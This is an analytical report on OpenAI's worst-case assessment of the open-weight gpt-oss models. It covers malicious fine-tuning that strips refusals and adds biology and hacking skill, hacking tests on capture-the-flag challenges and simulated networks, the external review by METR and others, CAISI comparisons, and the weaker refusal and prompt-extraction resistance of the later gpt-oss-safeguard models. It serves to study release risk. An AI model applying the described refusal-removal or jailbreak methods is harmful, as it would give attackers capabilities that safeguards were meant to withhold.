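If these figures are right, the lead of 3 to 5 points holds only when virology is excluded. gpt-oss was ahead of Perplexity by 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points on the other three tests but 8.4 points behind on virology, so its average lead over all four was about one point. OpenAI's stated figure would then overstate how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution.

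The virology score also fell at each stage of fine-tuning after OpenAI had removed the refusals. The total fall was about six questions out of 101, which could easily be chance, but it suggests that the extra training was not making the model better at biology in general.

Besides fixed questions, SecureBio gave gpt-oss longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. In the card, OpenAI says gpt-oss generally ranked above R1-0528 but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This is less favourable to gpt-oss than the averages in the paper. Both can be true if gpt-oss could answer set questions about as well as o3 but was less dependable on long tasks.

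### What halving the biology data showed

gpt-oss matched o4-mini on biology even though OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets. We can learn very little from this result about OpenAI's other measure, filtering out hazardous documents altogether, and Wallace and colleagues accept that an attacker might gain more by putting those documents back. OpenAI also did not train a second gpt-oss on the full biology data, which would have been the cleanest way to measure the effect, though a very expensive one.

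The comparison is harder to interpret because gpt-oss-120b did worse than o4-mini on general factual recall but about as well in biology. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall without browsing, the card reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8 per cent of questions correctly and o4-mini 23.4 per cent. The biology tests may depend on reasoning as much as recall, in which case filtering the training data was unlikely to change the scores much.

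### Hacking: three points below o3

For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high school and college ones, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model could browse the web, so OpenAI used o3 to find websites containing solutions and blocked them, along with any page that contained the answer to a challenge.

OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. On the professional challenges, the specially trained gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the card. It scored slightly higher than before the training, but Wallace and colleagues found the difference was within the margin of error.

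The researchers then tried several other ways to improve the model's performance. They trained it on successful solutions by an internal precursor of o3. They also had it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

### Five simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges are short exercises, but a real attack involves many connected steps, so OpenAI also tested the model on five simulated networks. In the hardest, which contained an online shop, the model had to exploit several weaknesses, including leaked passwords, and move from one machine to another. In one of the four easier networks, a badly written web server exposed the credentials for a cloud service. The model had to find these and use them to change a network rule.

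OpenAI ran each network 30 times, and no model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all five. They regard failure as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, but they don't think success would prove that it had reached High.

The two documents differ on how the models performed when OpenAI gave them a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with hints. OpenAI writes in the card that no model solved any network even with hints. Slightly different copies of gpt-oss might explain the difference.

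This discrepancy matters more than the others because a model that succeeds when given a plan mainly lacks planning, which the skilled attackers OpenAI worries about most could supply. If gpt-oss failed even with a plan, it would have been less useful to them.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. They fitted this formula to the scores they had:

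Percentage solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much the attempts resemble one another. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt adds less to the chance of success.

An example with invented values shows how much α matters. If p is 10 per cent, the model needs 14 attempts to reach 75 per cent when α is 1, and 174 attempts when α is 0.5.

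For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated 367 attempts. They call the method naive, and they give the target as 50 per cent instead of 75 under their chart, so the number is best read as "hundreds".

Needing hundreds of attempts would deter someone attacking a live system, because the defenders would probably notice. The researchers acknowledge that this would be less of an obstacle to someone looking for flaws in open-source code on a private computer. Open weights particularly suit this second kind of attacker, because nobody monitors a private copy of the model.

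### Why training helped more in biology

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, but neither improved hacking much. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after OpenAI had trained it to browse, gpt-oss didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent.

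The remaining factor, specialised training, had fairly little effect in either field. It added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on the four biology tests. In hacking, the general weaknesses described earlier, such as poor time management, limited its effect, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on tasks that require skills like managing time.

In the experiment, OpenAI's extra training could not make gpt-oss much more skilled than it already was, but it could give users access to knowledge that refusals had blocked and that the web could supplement. For a future open model, the abilities it has before fine-tuning are probably a better guide to the risk than any estimate of what an attacker might teach it, but only if the developer measures those abilities with refusals removed and useful tools attached.

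### Below o3, so below High

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. Under the Preparedness Framework, that finding was enough to allow the release. Wallace and colleagues say their paper did not aim to determine the risk level by itself, since the process also considers threat models and safeguards.

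The argument about absolute risk is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High because it was less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

The argument is fairly strong for hacking. Wallace and colleagues considered even the most capable released models well below the threshold, and gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any hacking test.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was closer to o3 in biology, averaging 50.3 across OpenAI's four tests to o3's 55.1. Nearly all of that difference comes from ProtocolQA, where gpt-oss was 11 points behind, and TroubleshootingBench, where it was 6.5 points behind. The two models scored almost the same on the long-form questions and tacit knowledge, and on average in SecureBio's tests.

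It is reasonable to give laboratory troubleshooting this much weight, because the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, and a novice is likely to get stuck in the laboratory even with all the right documents. In the card, OpenAI bases its conclusion on the same weakness, noting that gpt-oss missed the indicative thresholds for debugging procedures. It adds that a model unable to see images is of limited use in laboratory work that depends on them.

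The argument also depends on the judgement that o3 was below High. If o3 was only just below it, the evidence leaves gpt-oss a small margin. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT agent, as having reached High, the threshold it was ruling out for gpt-oss.

The scores are also only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues' training data covered cryptography challenges well but included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also note that other researchers had improved results by adding software that tracks progress and divides work among several copies of a model.

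### What gpt-oss added to existing open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models in general much more dangerous in biology. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI gave this question more weight than in earlier releases. The Safety Advisory Group had already found gpt-oss to be below High, so the question served as an additional check on the release rather than a justification for it.

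OpenAI answered no, writing in the model card that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning of its own. That claim is slightly overstated. An open rival beat gpt-oss on the long-form questions and another came within about a point on tacit knowledge, but the best rival was 4.4 points behind on ProtocolQA and 7.3 behind on TroubleshootingBench. "Most" is accurate only if the ProtocolQA gap, roughly five questions out of 108, counts as close.

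OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they appeared partway through the assessment. It wrote that these newer models had advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly push the frontier. On the published scores, however, adding them reduced gpt-oss's lead on only one of the four tests, tacit knowledge, where gpt-oss led R1 by 7.0 points but Kimi K2 by only 1.1. R1 already beat gpt-oss on the long-form questions, and it remained the best open rival on both troubleshooting tests.

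OpenAI made no such comparison for hacking, where o3 was its only baseline. The marginal argument therefore covers biology alone.

Wallace and colleagues first wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the release would do limited new harm. The later wording emphasises the marginal argument, although the formal decision depended on the absolute one.

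### A fairer comparison with the rivals

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and let it browse, but did neither for the rival open models. It used jailbreak prompts to get around those models' refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this method underestimates what an attacker could do with the rival models.

The published scores allow a fairer comparison between the rival models and the version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed but without browsing or biology training.

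| Test | Lead of fully fine-tuned gpt-oss over best open rival | Lead without browsing or biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | −5.3 | −14.3 |
| Tacit knowledge | +1.1 | −7.6 |
| ProtocolQA | +4.4 | −1.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +7.3 | +5.3 |

When compared on equal terms, gpt-oss scored lower than the best other open model on three of the four tests. This result supports OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small more strongly than the company's own comparison does.

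The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where even the shipped gpt-oss did significantly better than the rivals. The test measures the practical help that a novice would need most. The release therefore did add some troubleshooting capability, though the model still failed about three-quarters of the questions. Its weakness in this skill kept it below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues point out that test scores also leave out practical differences between models, such as how reliable they are and how easy they are to run and fine-tune. DeepSeek R1 is more than five times the size of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single processor, so somebody who could never have used R1 might be able to use gpt-oss. But errors would make gpt-oss-120b less useful. Without browsing, it gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, and a novice would have trouble telling which answers to trust.

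### How small steps reach a threshold

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical even if no single release added much risk. For example, if the threshold were 50, the best open model scored 40, and each new release scored 2 points more than the last, the fifth release would reach the threshold.

| Release | Score | Added to the best open model | Distance to the threshold |
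|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 48 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

The fifth release reaches the threshold. If the tests have a margin of error of 3 points, a realistic figure for some of the tests OpenAI used, each developer can honestly report that its model made no clear difference. The five releases may also come from different companies, none of which feels responsible for the total.

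Something similar happened on a small scale during the gpt-oss assessment. The release of Kimi K2 reduced gpt-oss's lead on tacit knowledge, although gpt-oss's capabilities had not changed.

A developer can avoid the problem by comparing each model with a fixed starting point. Measured against the original 40, the fifth release adds 10 points. The developer can instead enforce the absolute threshold whatever rivals have done, but this works only if the tests are accurate. Suppose they underestimate every model by 3 points because the testers could not draw out its full ability. The fifth release then appears to score 47 and the sixth 49, so both pass. The seventh appears to score 51 and fails, but by then two models at or above the threshold are already available to download.

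## August 2025 to 2026: how outsiders judged the gpt-oss assessment

OpenAI designed the gpt-oss tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant. Before the release, it asked outsiders to criticise its method. Their advice improved the tests and made the verdict depend less on a single benchmark. But OpenAI did not ask them whether it should publish the weights, and it has never published its rule for deciding when a model has reached High capability in biology.

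### What the reviewers could see and ask for

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit security flaws. METR published an account of its part in the review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release.

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks it used for malicious fine-tuning, and transcripts from its tests. OpenAI says the reviewers then had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors.

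The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, the closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. According to METR, OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' advice. This order was sensible because OpenAI could still change the experiments in response to criticism. But METR relied on the published paper to check how OpenAI had followed the advice, and by then the weights were already public.

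OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve elicitation or add a test. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That deadline would almost certainly have ruled out training a second gpt-oss on the full biology data, or watching novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help.

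METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge the merits of releasing its weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the result. An attacker could build on that version without paying for the training. OpenAI can't prevent this, so the omission is fairly important.

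### The nondisclosure agreement

METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, in a discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High capability. OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential.

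METR criticized those criteria more than any other part of the assessment, so the edit removed evidence where readers would have found it most useful. METR did at least disclose the edit and what it was about.

These terms are normal for OpenAI's outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require written approval before an assessor publishes anything and make the outputs of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

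OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, some of which concerned how to make a model more dangerous. But it also had the final say over what METR, its reviewer, could publish about it. Readers can reasonably trust the criticisms METR made, but METR may have had others it didn't publish.

### Why OpenAI asked for a review instead of a repeat

OpenAI said in November 2025 that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for malicious fine-tuning on this scale. It therefore thought outsiders would contribute more by checking its methods than by repeating the work. For GPT-5, a closed model, it had let outside groups run their own tests on early versions, including some with fewer safety measures.

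The explanation is convincing for the training itself, which might cost millions of dollars, but less so for the testing that followed. SecureBio tested a biology version that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. A security firm could have tested the hacking version in the same way, but OpenAI describes no outside test of it.

### The two sets of counts

OpenAI and METR each counted the recommendations and how many OpenAI had followed.

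| | All reviewers, as counted by OpenAI | METR alone, as counted by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 |
| Adopted | 11 | 8 |
| Marked urgent | 12 | 6 |
| Urgent and adopted | 9 | 5, plus 1 partly |

METR also writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The card gives no separate total for METR's recommendations, and the figures in METR's table add up to 8. The difference probably comes from the recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI lists it as implemented, while METR considers it only partly addressed.

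The two sets of urgent recommendations are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, only 5 are left for SecureBio and Kang, yet 6 of the urgent ones are not on METR's urgent list. OpenAI may have merged similar suggestions from different reviewers. A recommendation that METR considered routine would then count as urgent if SecureBio or Kang had marked it urgent.

METR's breakdown of its recommendations shows that OpenAI adopted 5 of the 7 on elicitation but only 2 of the 6 for additional tests. OpenAI was therefore more willing to push the model harder on the tests it had already chosen than to add new ones.

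OpenAI has given public reasons for declining only 3 of the 11 recommendations it did not adopt, the 3 that reviewers had marked urgent. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for the other METR recommendations it declined, but those reasons are not public.

### What OpenAI changed

The reviewers found at least one problem. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct a faulty laboratory procedure, and reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran it on all the models.

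The most important change was a second test of laboratory troubleshooting, TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI says it added the test in response to the reviewers. Before that, the evidence that gpt-oss was weak at troubleshooting came largely from ProtocolQA.

OpenAI also made several smaller changes:

- It replaced an outdated virology test with the latest version and added one that needed no images.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.
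- It explained who the human experts were and how it had calculated their scores.
- It asked its own researchers to check the training settings, and changed them where that would make the model more capable.
- It set out what it assumed about an attacker's money, skills and data, though it left more detailed cost estimates for later.

None of these changes brought gpt-oss up to the expert level in troubleshooting. But readers of the final paper can tell whether the model scored low because it refused to answer or because it lacked the ability.

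### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

METR considers all six of its urgent recommendations at least partly addressed, so the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined presumably came from SecureBio or Kang.

The reviewers wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N in all its tests, a technique in which the model produces several answers and it or another model picks the best one. OpenAI replied that it had already done some experiments of this kind and expected little more from repeating every test this way. It had tried a version of the technique for hacking, with small gains.

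The reviewers thought ProtocolQA covered real troubleshooting too poorly to count towards the threshold. OpenAI kept the test because it provided a safety signal the other tests did not, and removing it would have left a major gap. OpenAI also said broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

This recommendation would have made it easier for a model to reach High. ProtocolQA was the one biology test in OpenAI's earlier set on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Without it, and before TroubleshootingBench existed, OpenAI's test scores would have given it little reason to keep o3 below the threshold.

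The reviewers asked how capable gpt-oss would be when combined with a stronger closed model. Someone could ask the closed model all the questions that look harmless, and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so testing the combination would show little about how well an open model could fill the gaps in a real attack.

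This is a fair reason not to run the comparison with those questions, but the risk remains unmeasured. OpenAI judged gpt-oss mostly by how it performed with a web browser or a terminal, but without other models. An attacker could also use any other model on the market, and might need gpt-oss only for the small part of the work that a closed model refuses.

### What counts as High?

METR's main objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High capability, such as which expert baselines the model has to beat. METR asked OpenAI to provide such criteria, explain the reasons for them, and explain why it included ProtocolQA among the tests.

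METR asked about ProtocolQA in particular because o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests then in use. ProtocolQA therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High. OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on gpt-oss being less capable than o3, so any doubt about how OpenAI had classified o3 also applied to gpt-oss.

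METR's count of three also depends on the baseline. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 scored higher than a strong individual expert but lower than the experts' consensus. If the consensus is the right comparison, o3 beat the experts on only two of the four tests.

The example below applies hypothetical rules to the five biology tests in the model card: long-form questions, virology, tacit knowledge, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The results follow from the published scores and are the same for o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

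| Possible rule for High capability | Tests passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the experts on most tests, using the individual baseline for tacit knowledge | 3 of 5 | High |
| Beat the experts on most tests, using the consensus baseline for tacit knowledge | 2 of 5 | Below High |
| Beat the experts on every test | 2 or 3 of 5 | Below High |
| Beat the experts on both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench | 0 of 2 | Below High |

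OpenAI can't have been using the first rule, because it judged o3 to be below High. The other three all fit its decisions so far but could lead to different verdicts on a future model. A model that beat the experts at troubleshooting but trailed the consensus on tacit knowledge would reach High under the fourth rule but not under the third. Outsiders could not tell from what OpenAI published about gpt-oss which verdict the company would reach.

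### OpenAI's reply to METR

OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". It also said ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure.

METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework. There is a reasonable case for using judgement instead of a fixed rule, because any single test can be faulty, as ProtocolQA had been, and a fixed rule could then force a bad decision.

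METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to get the verdict they want. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or what procedure it had followed.

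That procedure matters because OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench during the assessment. OpenAI published an indicative threshold for the benchmark but has not said whether it set that threshold before testing gpt-oss. It also hasn't said who can change a threshold, or how far the "holistic" part of the process can depart from one.

METR would prefer developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that this is difficult when tests change, and suggests that developers could instead update the thresholds regularly, as long as they show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. OpenAI would lose very little by doing this, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a threshold such as "beat the median expert on ProtocolQA", and OpenAI had already published the experts' scores.

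In its November 2025 account of the review, OpenAI wrote that the assessors had pointed out gaps relevant to the decision and that it had addressed them. It did not mention the objection METR had published less than four weeks earlier. The secrecy also matters more for an open release than a closed one, because OpenAI could do little about outside criticism of its threshold once gpt-oss was public.

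### Peer review

The paper by Wallace and colleagues also passed peer review and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Its acceptance is a good sign that other researchers found the method worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that the release was safe, because the paper was not meant to make a final judgement on that. OpenAI also kept the modified models and part of the training data private, so readers cannot fully check the scores.

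### The US government's hacking tests

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models in biology but not in hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, later made part of the missing comparison. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that used gpt-oss as one of four American reference models. In December it published a table that also included Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model released on 6 November.

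CAISI used two public hacking benchmarks. CVE-Bench, which Kang helped write, tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real web applications. Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag challenges. Each score is the percentage of tasks a model solved.

| | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
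| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |

gpt-oss beat R1-0528, the rival OpenAI had first used for its biology comparison, by 6 points on one test and 14 on the other. It even scored slightly higher on Cybench than Claude Opus 4, a closed Anthropic model. This suggests that gpt-oss added more to open models' hacking ability than to their knowledge of biology. The table doesn't include the original Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, both of which were available when OpenAI released gpt-oss, so its lead over the best open model of the time may have been smaller.

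These results are consistent with OpenAI's formal verdict, which concerned absolute risk. GPT-5 was well ahead of gpt-oss on both tests, and OpenAI had judged even its most capable released models to be well below High in hacking. But the results show that OpenAI left out a comparison that would have been less favourable to the release. It could have made that comparison fairly easily, since Wallace and colleagues were already using Cybench to decide when to stop training their hacking version.

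gpt-oss did not keep its lead for long. Kimi K2 Thinking overtook it on CVE-Bench three months after its release, though not on Cybench. CAISI has since described GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, and found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, outperformed it.

Test scores also don't measure how many people use a model. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in its own first month, and 10 per cent as many as DeepSeek R1, according to CAISI. So people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1. Most of them surely had harmless purposes, but any mistake in the gpt-oss assessment would have affected far more downloaded copies than a similar mistake about Kimi K2 Thinking.

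CAISI also found that American models as a group resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's, but it noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how robust they are.

### Would a stronger attempt have changed the result?

Test scores can differ widely even between competent testers. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, CAISI's table gives gpt-oss 42.6 per cent, whereas OpenAI reported 62.4 for the larger gpt-oss model. On graduate-level science questions, CAISI's figure is 71.2 and OpenAI's is 80.1. CAISI may have used different software, a lower reasoning setting or the smaller model. Whatever the reason, its hacking scores may also understate what gpt-oss can do.

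Even if a better-equipped attacker could have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, the verdict would probably not have changed, at least if OpenAI requires a model to match the experts at troubleshooting. In biology, the fine-tuned model would have needed about 6 more correct answers out of 52 to reach the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which would have raised its score by roughly 40 per cent. To match the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, it would have had to nearly double its score. OpenAI's own training had not produced gains close to either of these.

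The main evidence for this still comes from OpenAI's experiments, but OpenAI did not try some obvious options that might have improved performance. Wallace and colleagues list several, including specialised security software, combinations of different models, and a separate model to judge which answer is best. The last is close to the best-of-N technique that the reviewers had recommended as urgent. For biology, OpenAI reports a related experiment only on multiple-choice questions, not on the written troubleshooting questions that mattered most to the verdict.

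Outsiders can try these methods themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights allow more open research and testing. For example, a university group can attach new software to gpt-oss without asking OpenAI. Repeating the large-scale reinforcement learning would be much harder. A group that did find a way to bring gpt-oss up to the threshold would face a hard decision about whether to publish it, because OpenAI couldn't fix the copies already in circulation.

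Even with more elicitation, these scores would not show how much the model helps a real novice. The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but all five tests in OpenAI's card consist of written questions. Laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are hard to put into words, such as handling a sample without contaminating it. A model could match experts on the written questions and still not help a novice complete the laboratory work. It could also help a novice a good deal despite scoring below experts, because novices start with much less knowledge. A trial in which novices did harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would measure this more directly, though nobody could have run one in 14 business days.

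## August 2025 to 2026: later open releases by Nvidia, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI

On 29 October 2025, less than three months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It argued that the results of its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss still applied, and it did not report another round. The argument was reasonable because OpenAI had made both models from gpt-oss. Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI could not rely on those results for their own open models.

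### gpt-oss-safeguard: relying on the earlier tests

The safeguard models are for content moderation. A website gives the model its written rules and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model must apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger safeguard model did this 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 43.2 per cent for gpt-5-thinking, a closed OpenAI model.

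OpenAI addresses catastrophic risk in two sentences. It says that it trained the models "without any additional biological or cybersecurity data", and that its worst-case assessment of gpt-oss therefore covers them too. OpenAI does not mention the Preparedness Framework in the report, but its argument closely resembles the framework's exemption for fine-tuned models, which applies unless there is reason to expect a jump in capability.

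Other results in the report suggest there was no jump. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, at the highest reasoning setting, the larger safeguard model averaged 80.9 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 81.3. The smaller safeguard model averaged 76.8 and gpt-oss-20b 75.7. On SimpleQA, the larger safeguard model did slightly worse than the model it came from, and the smaller one did slightly better. Another reason to accept the argument is that anyone who wants to build a dangerous model can still download gpt-oss itself, so the safeguard versions add risk only if they are a better starting point.

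The argument is weaker for the smaller model because OpenAI had fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b as an attacker would. It presumed that the results also held for gpt-oss-20b, and then for a model made from gpt-oss-20b. Both assumptions are plausible, but the evidence comes from a model more than five times as large.

OpenAI also tested how the safeguard models behave as ordinary chatbots. It doesn't recommend this use, but it recognised that nobody can prevent it with an open model. The table shows how often each model avoided unsafe answers in long, realistic conversations.

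| Subject of the request | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 58.5% |
| Intent to self-harm | 95.0% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| Illegal sexual content | 91.9% | 92.5% | 85.2% | 91.8% |

Each of OpenAI's safeguard models scored lower than the gpt-oss model it came from in 9 of the 11 categories. OpenAI was generous in describing them as generally on par with gpt-oss, with "some minor degradations in certain categories". The smaller model's score fell by almost 9 points on violent wrongdoing. It also resisted only 43.9 per cent of attempts to trick it into saying a phrase that a developer had forbidden, compared with 66.1 per cent for the model it came from. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand why the models had become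 worse at following the order of priority among instructions.

Refusal rates are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, but these show how easily refusals weaken. OpenAI was training models to recognise harmful content, and apparently still made them more likely to produce some of it. A business that fine-tunes gpt-oss for a purpose unrelated to safety could easily have the same effect on it without noticing.

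For this release, OpenAI worked with ROOST, a group that promotes open tools for online safety. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, ROOST helped identify what developers needed, test the model and write its documentation. This outside help was useful, but it differed from the work METR and SecureBio had done for gpt-oss.

### Has OpenAI released a successor to gpt-oss?

OpenAI does not appear to have released another general-purpose open-weight language model by December 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b on its Hugging Face page as its most advanced open model. It also listed circuit-sparsity there, a text-generating model with only 0.4 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of gpt-oss-20b.

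The same month, OpenAI published the weights of Privacy Filter, which finds personal details in a text so that software can black them out. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter*, the model has about 1.5 billion parameters and recognises eight kinds of information, such as phone numbers and passwords. OpenAI started with a model trained to continue text, then adapted it to label text. A model this small that only labels text could reasonably be presumed to be low-risk.

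OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 contains GPT-5.6, several GPT-6 models and other products, but no open-weight language model. Its next major release, on 17 November, was GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It offered both through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

OpenAI has therefore apparently not had to apply its method to an open model built with the help of a flagship above a threshold. That would be harder than assessing gpt-oss, because performing worse than the flagship would no longer be evidence that the open model is below the threshold.

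### Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5

Nvidia kept releasing open language models throughout this period. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. This makes them faster, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

The sizes below come mainly from Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充。1200億パラメータのSuper VL、24GBで動くBoltも* (2026).

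| Model | Date | Parameters | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Fairly small systems |
| Nemotron 3 Super | By April 2026 | 120 billion | Powerful servers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | Data centres |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Servers handling many requests |
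| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion active) | From data centres to small specialised computers |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | October 2026 | 74 billion (9 billion active) | Home computers with a 24-gigabyte graphics card |

Nvidia releases more than most developers do. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to publish the weights, the training software, the recipes and all the training data it had the right to redistribute. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it released the smallest model in two versions, one of which had only been pre-trained. Like the pre-trained Gemma models, that version had no later safety training to remove.

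This openness also helps outsiders check Nvidia's work. OpenAI did not release gpt-oss's training data, so outsiders have to take its word that it filtered out hazardous biology. Outsiders can search the data Nvidia publishes for such material. They could also remove it and train a small model on the rest, which would be a much cleaner test of filtering than OpenAI's comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini.

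The material on safety is less detailed. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train Ultra on safety, as well as on reasoning, coding and agent tasks. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the report on another model in the family, credits 21 people for work on safety, though the list of names doesn't show what they measured. One of them, Barnaby Simkin, is also the first person named on Nvidia's risk document, so the people who wrote the company's rules seem to be involved with the models.

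For Ultra, Nvidia reports testing whether the model delivers comparable outcomes regardless of nine characteristics, including age, ethnicity and religion. This bias test addresses the discrimination hazard in Nvidia's risk document, but it doesn't assess risks from hacking, weapons or manipulation.

NVIDIA (2026) describes Ultra in its model card as a "frontier-scale general purpose" model for complex agents and high-stakes analysis. This seems to conflict with Nvidia's statement in its risk document that it builds no frontier models, though "frontier-scale" may refer only to the model's size. On Nvidia's own figures, Ultra was about as accurate as GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5, other leading open models of the time, so it would not meet the company's narrow formal definition of a frontier model.

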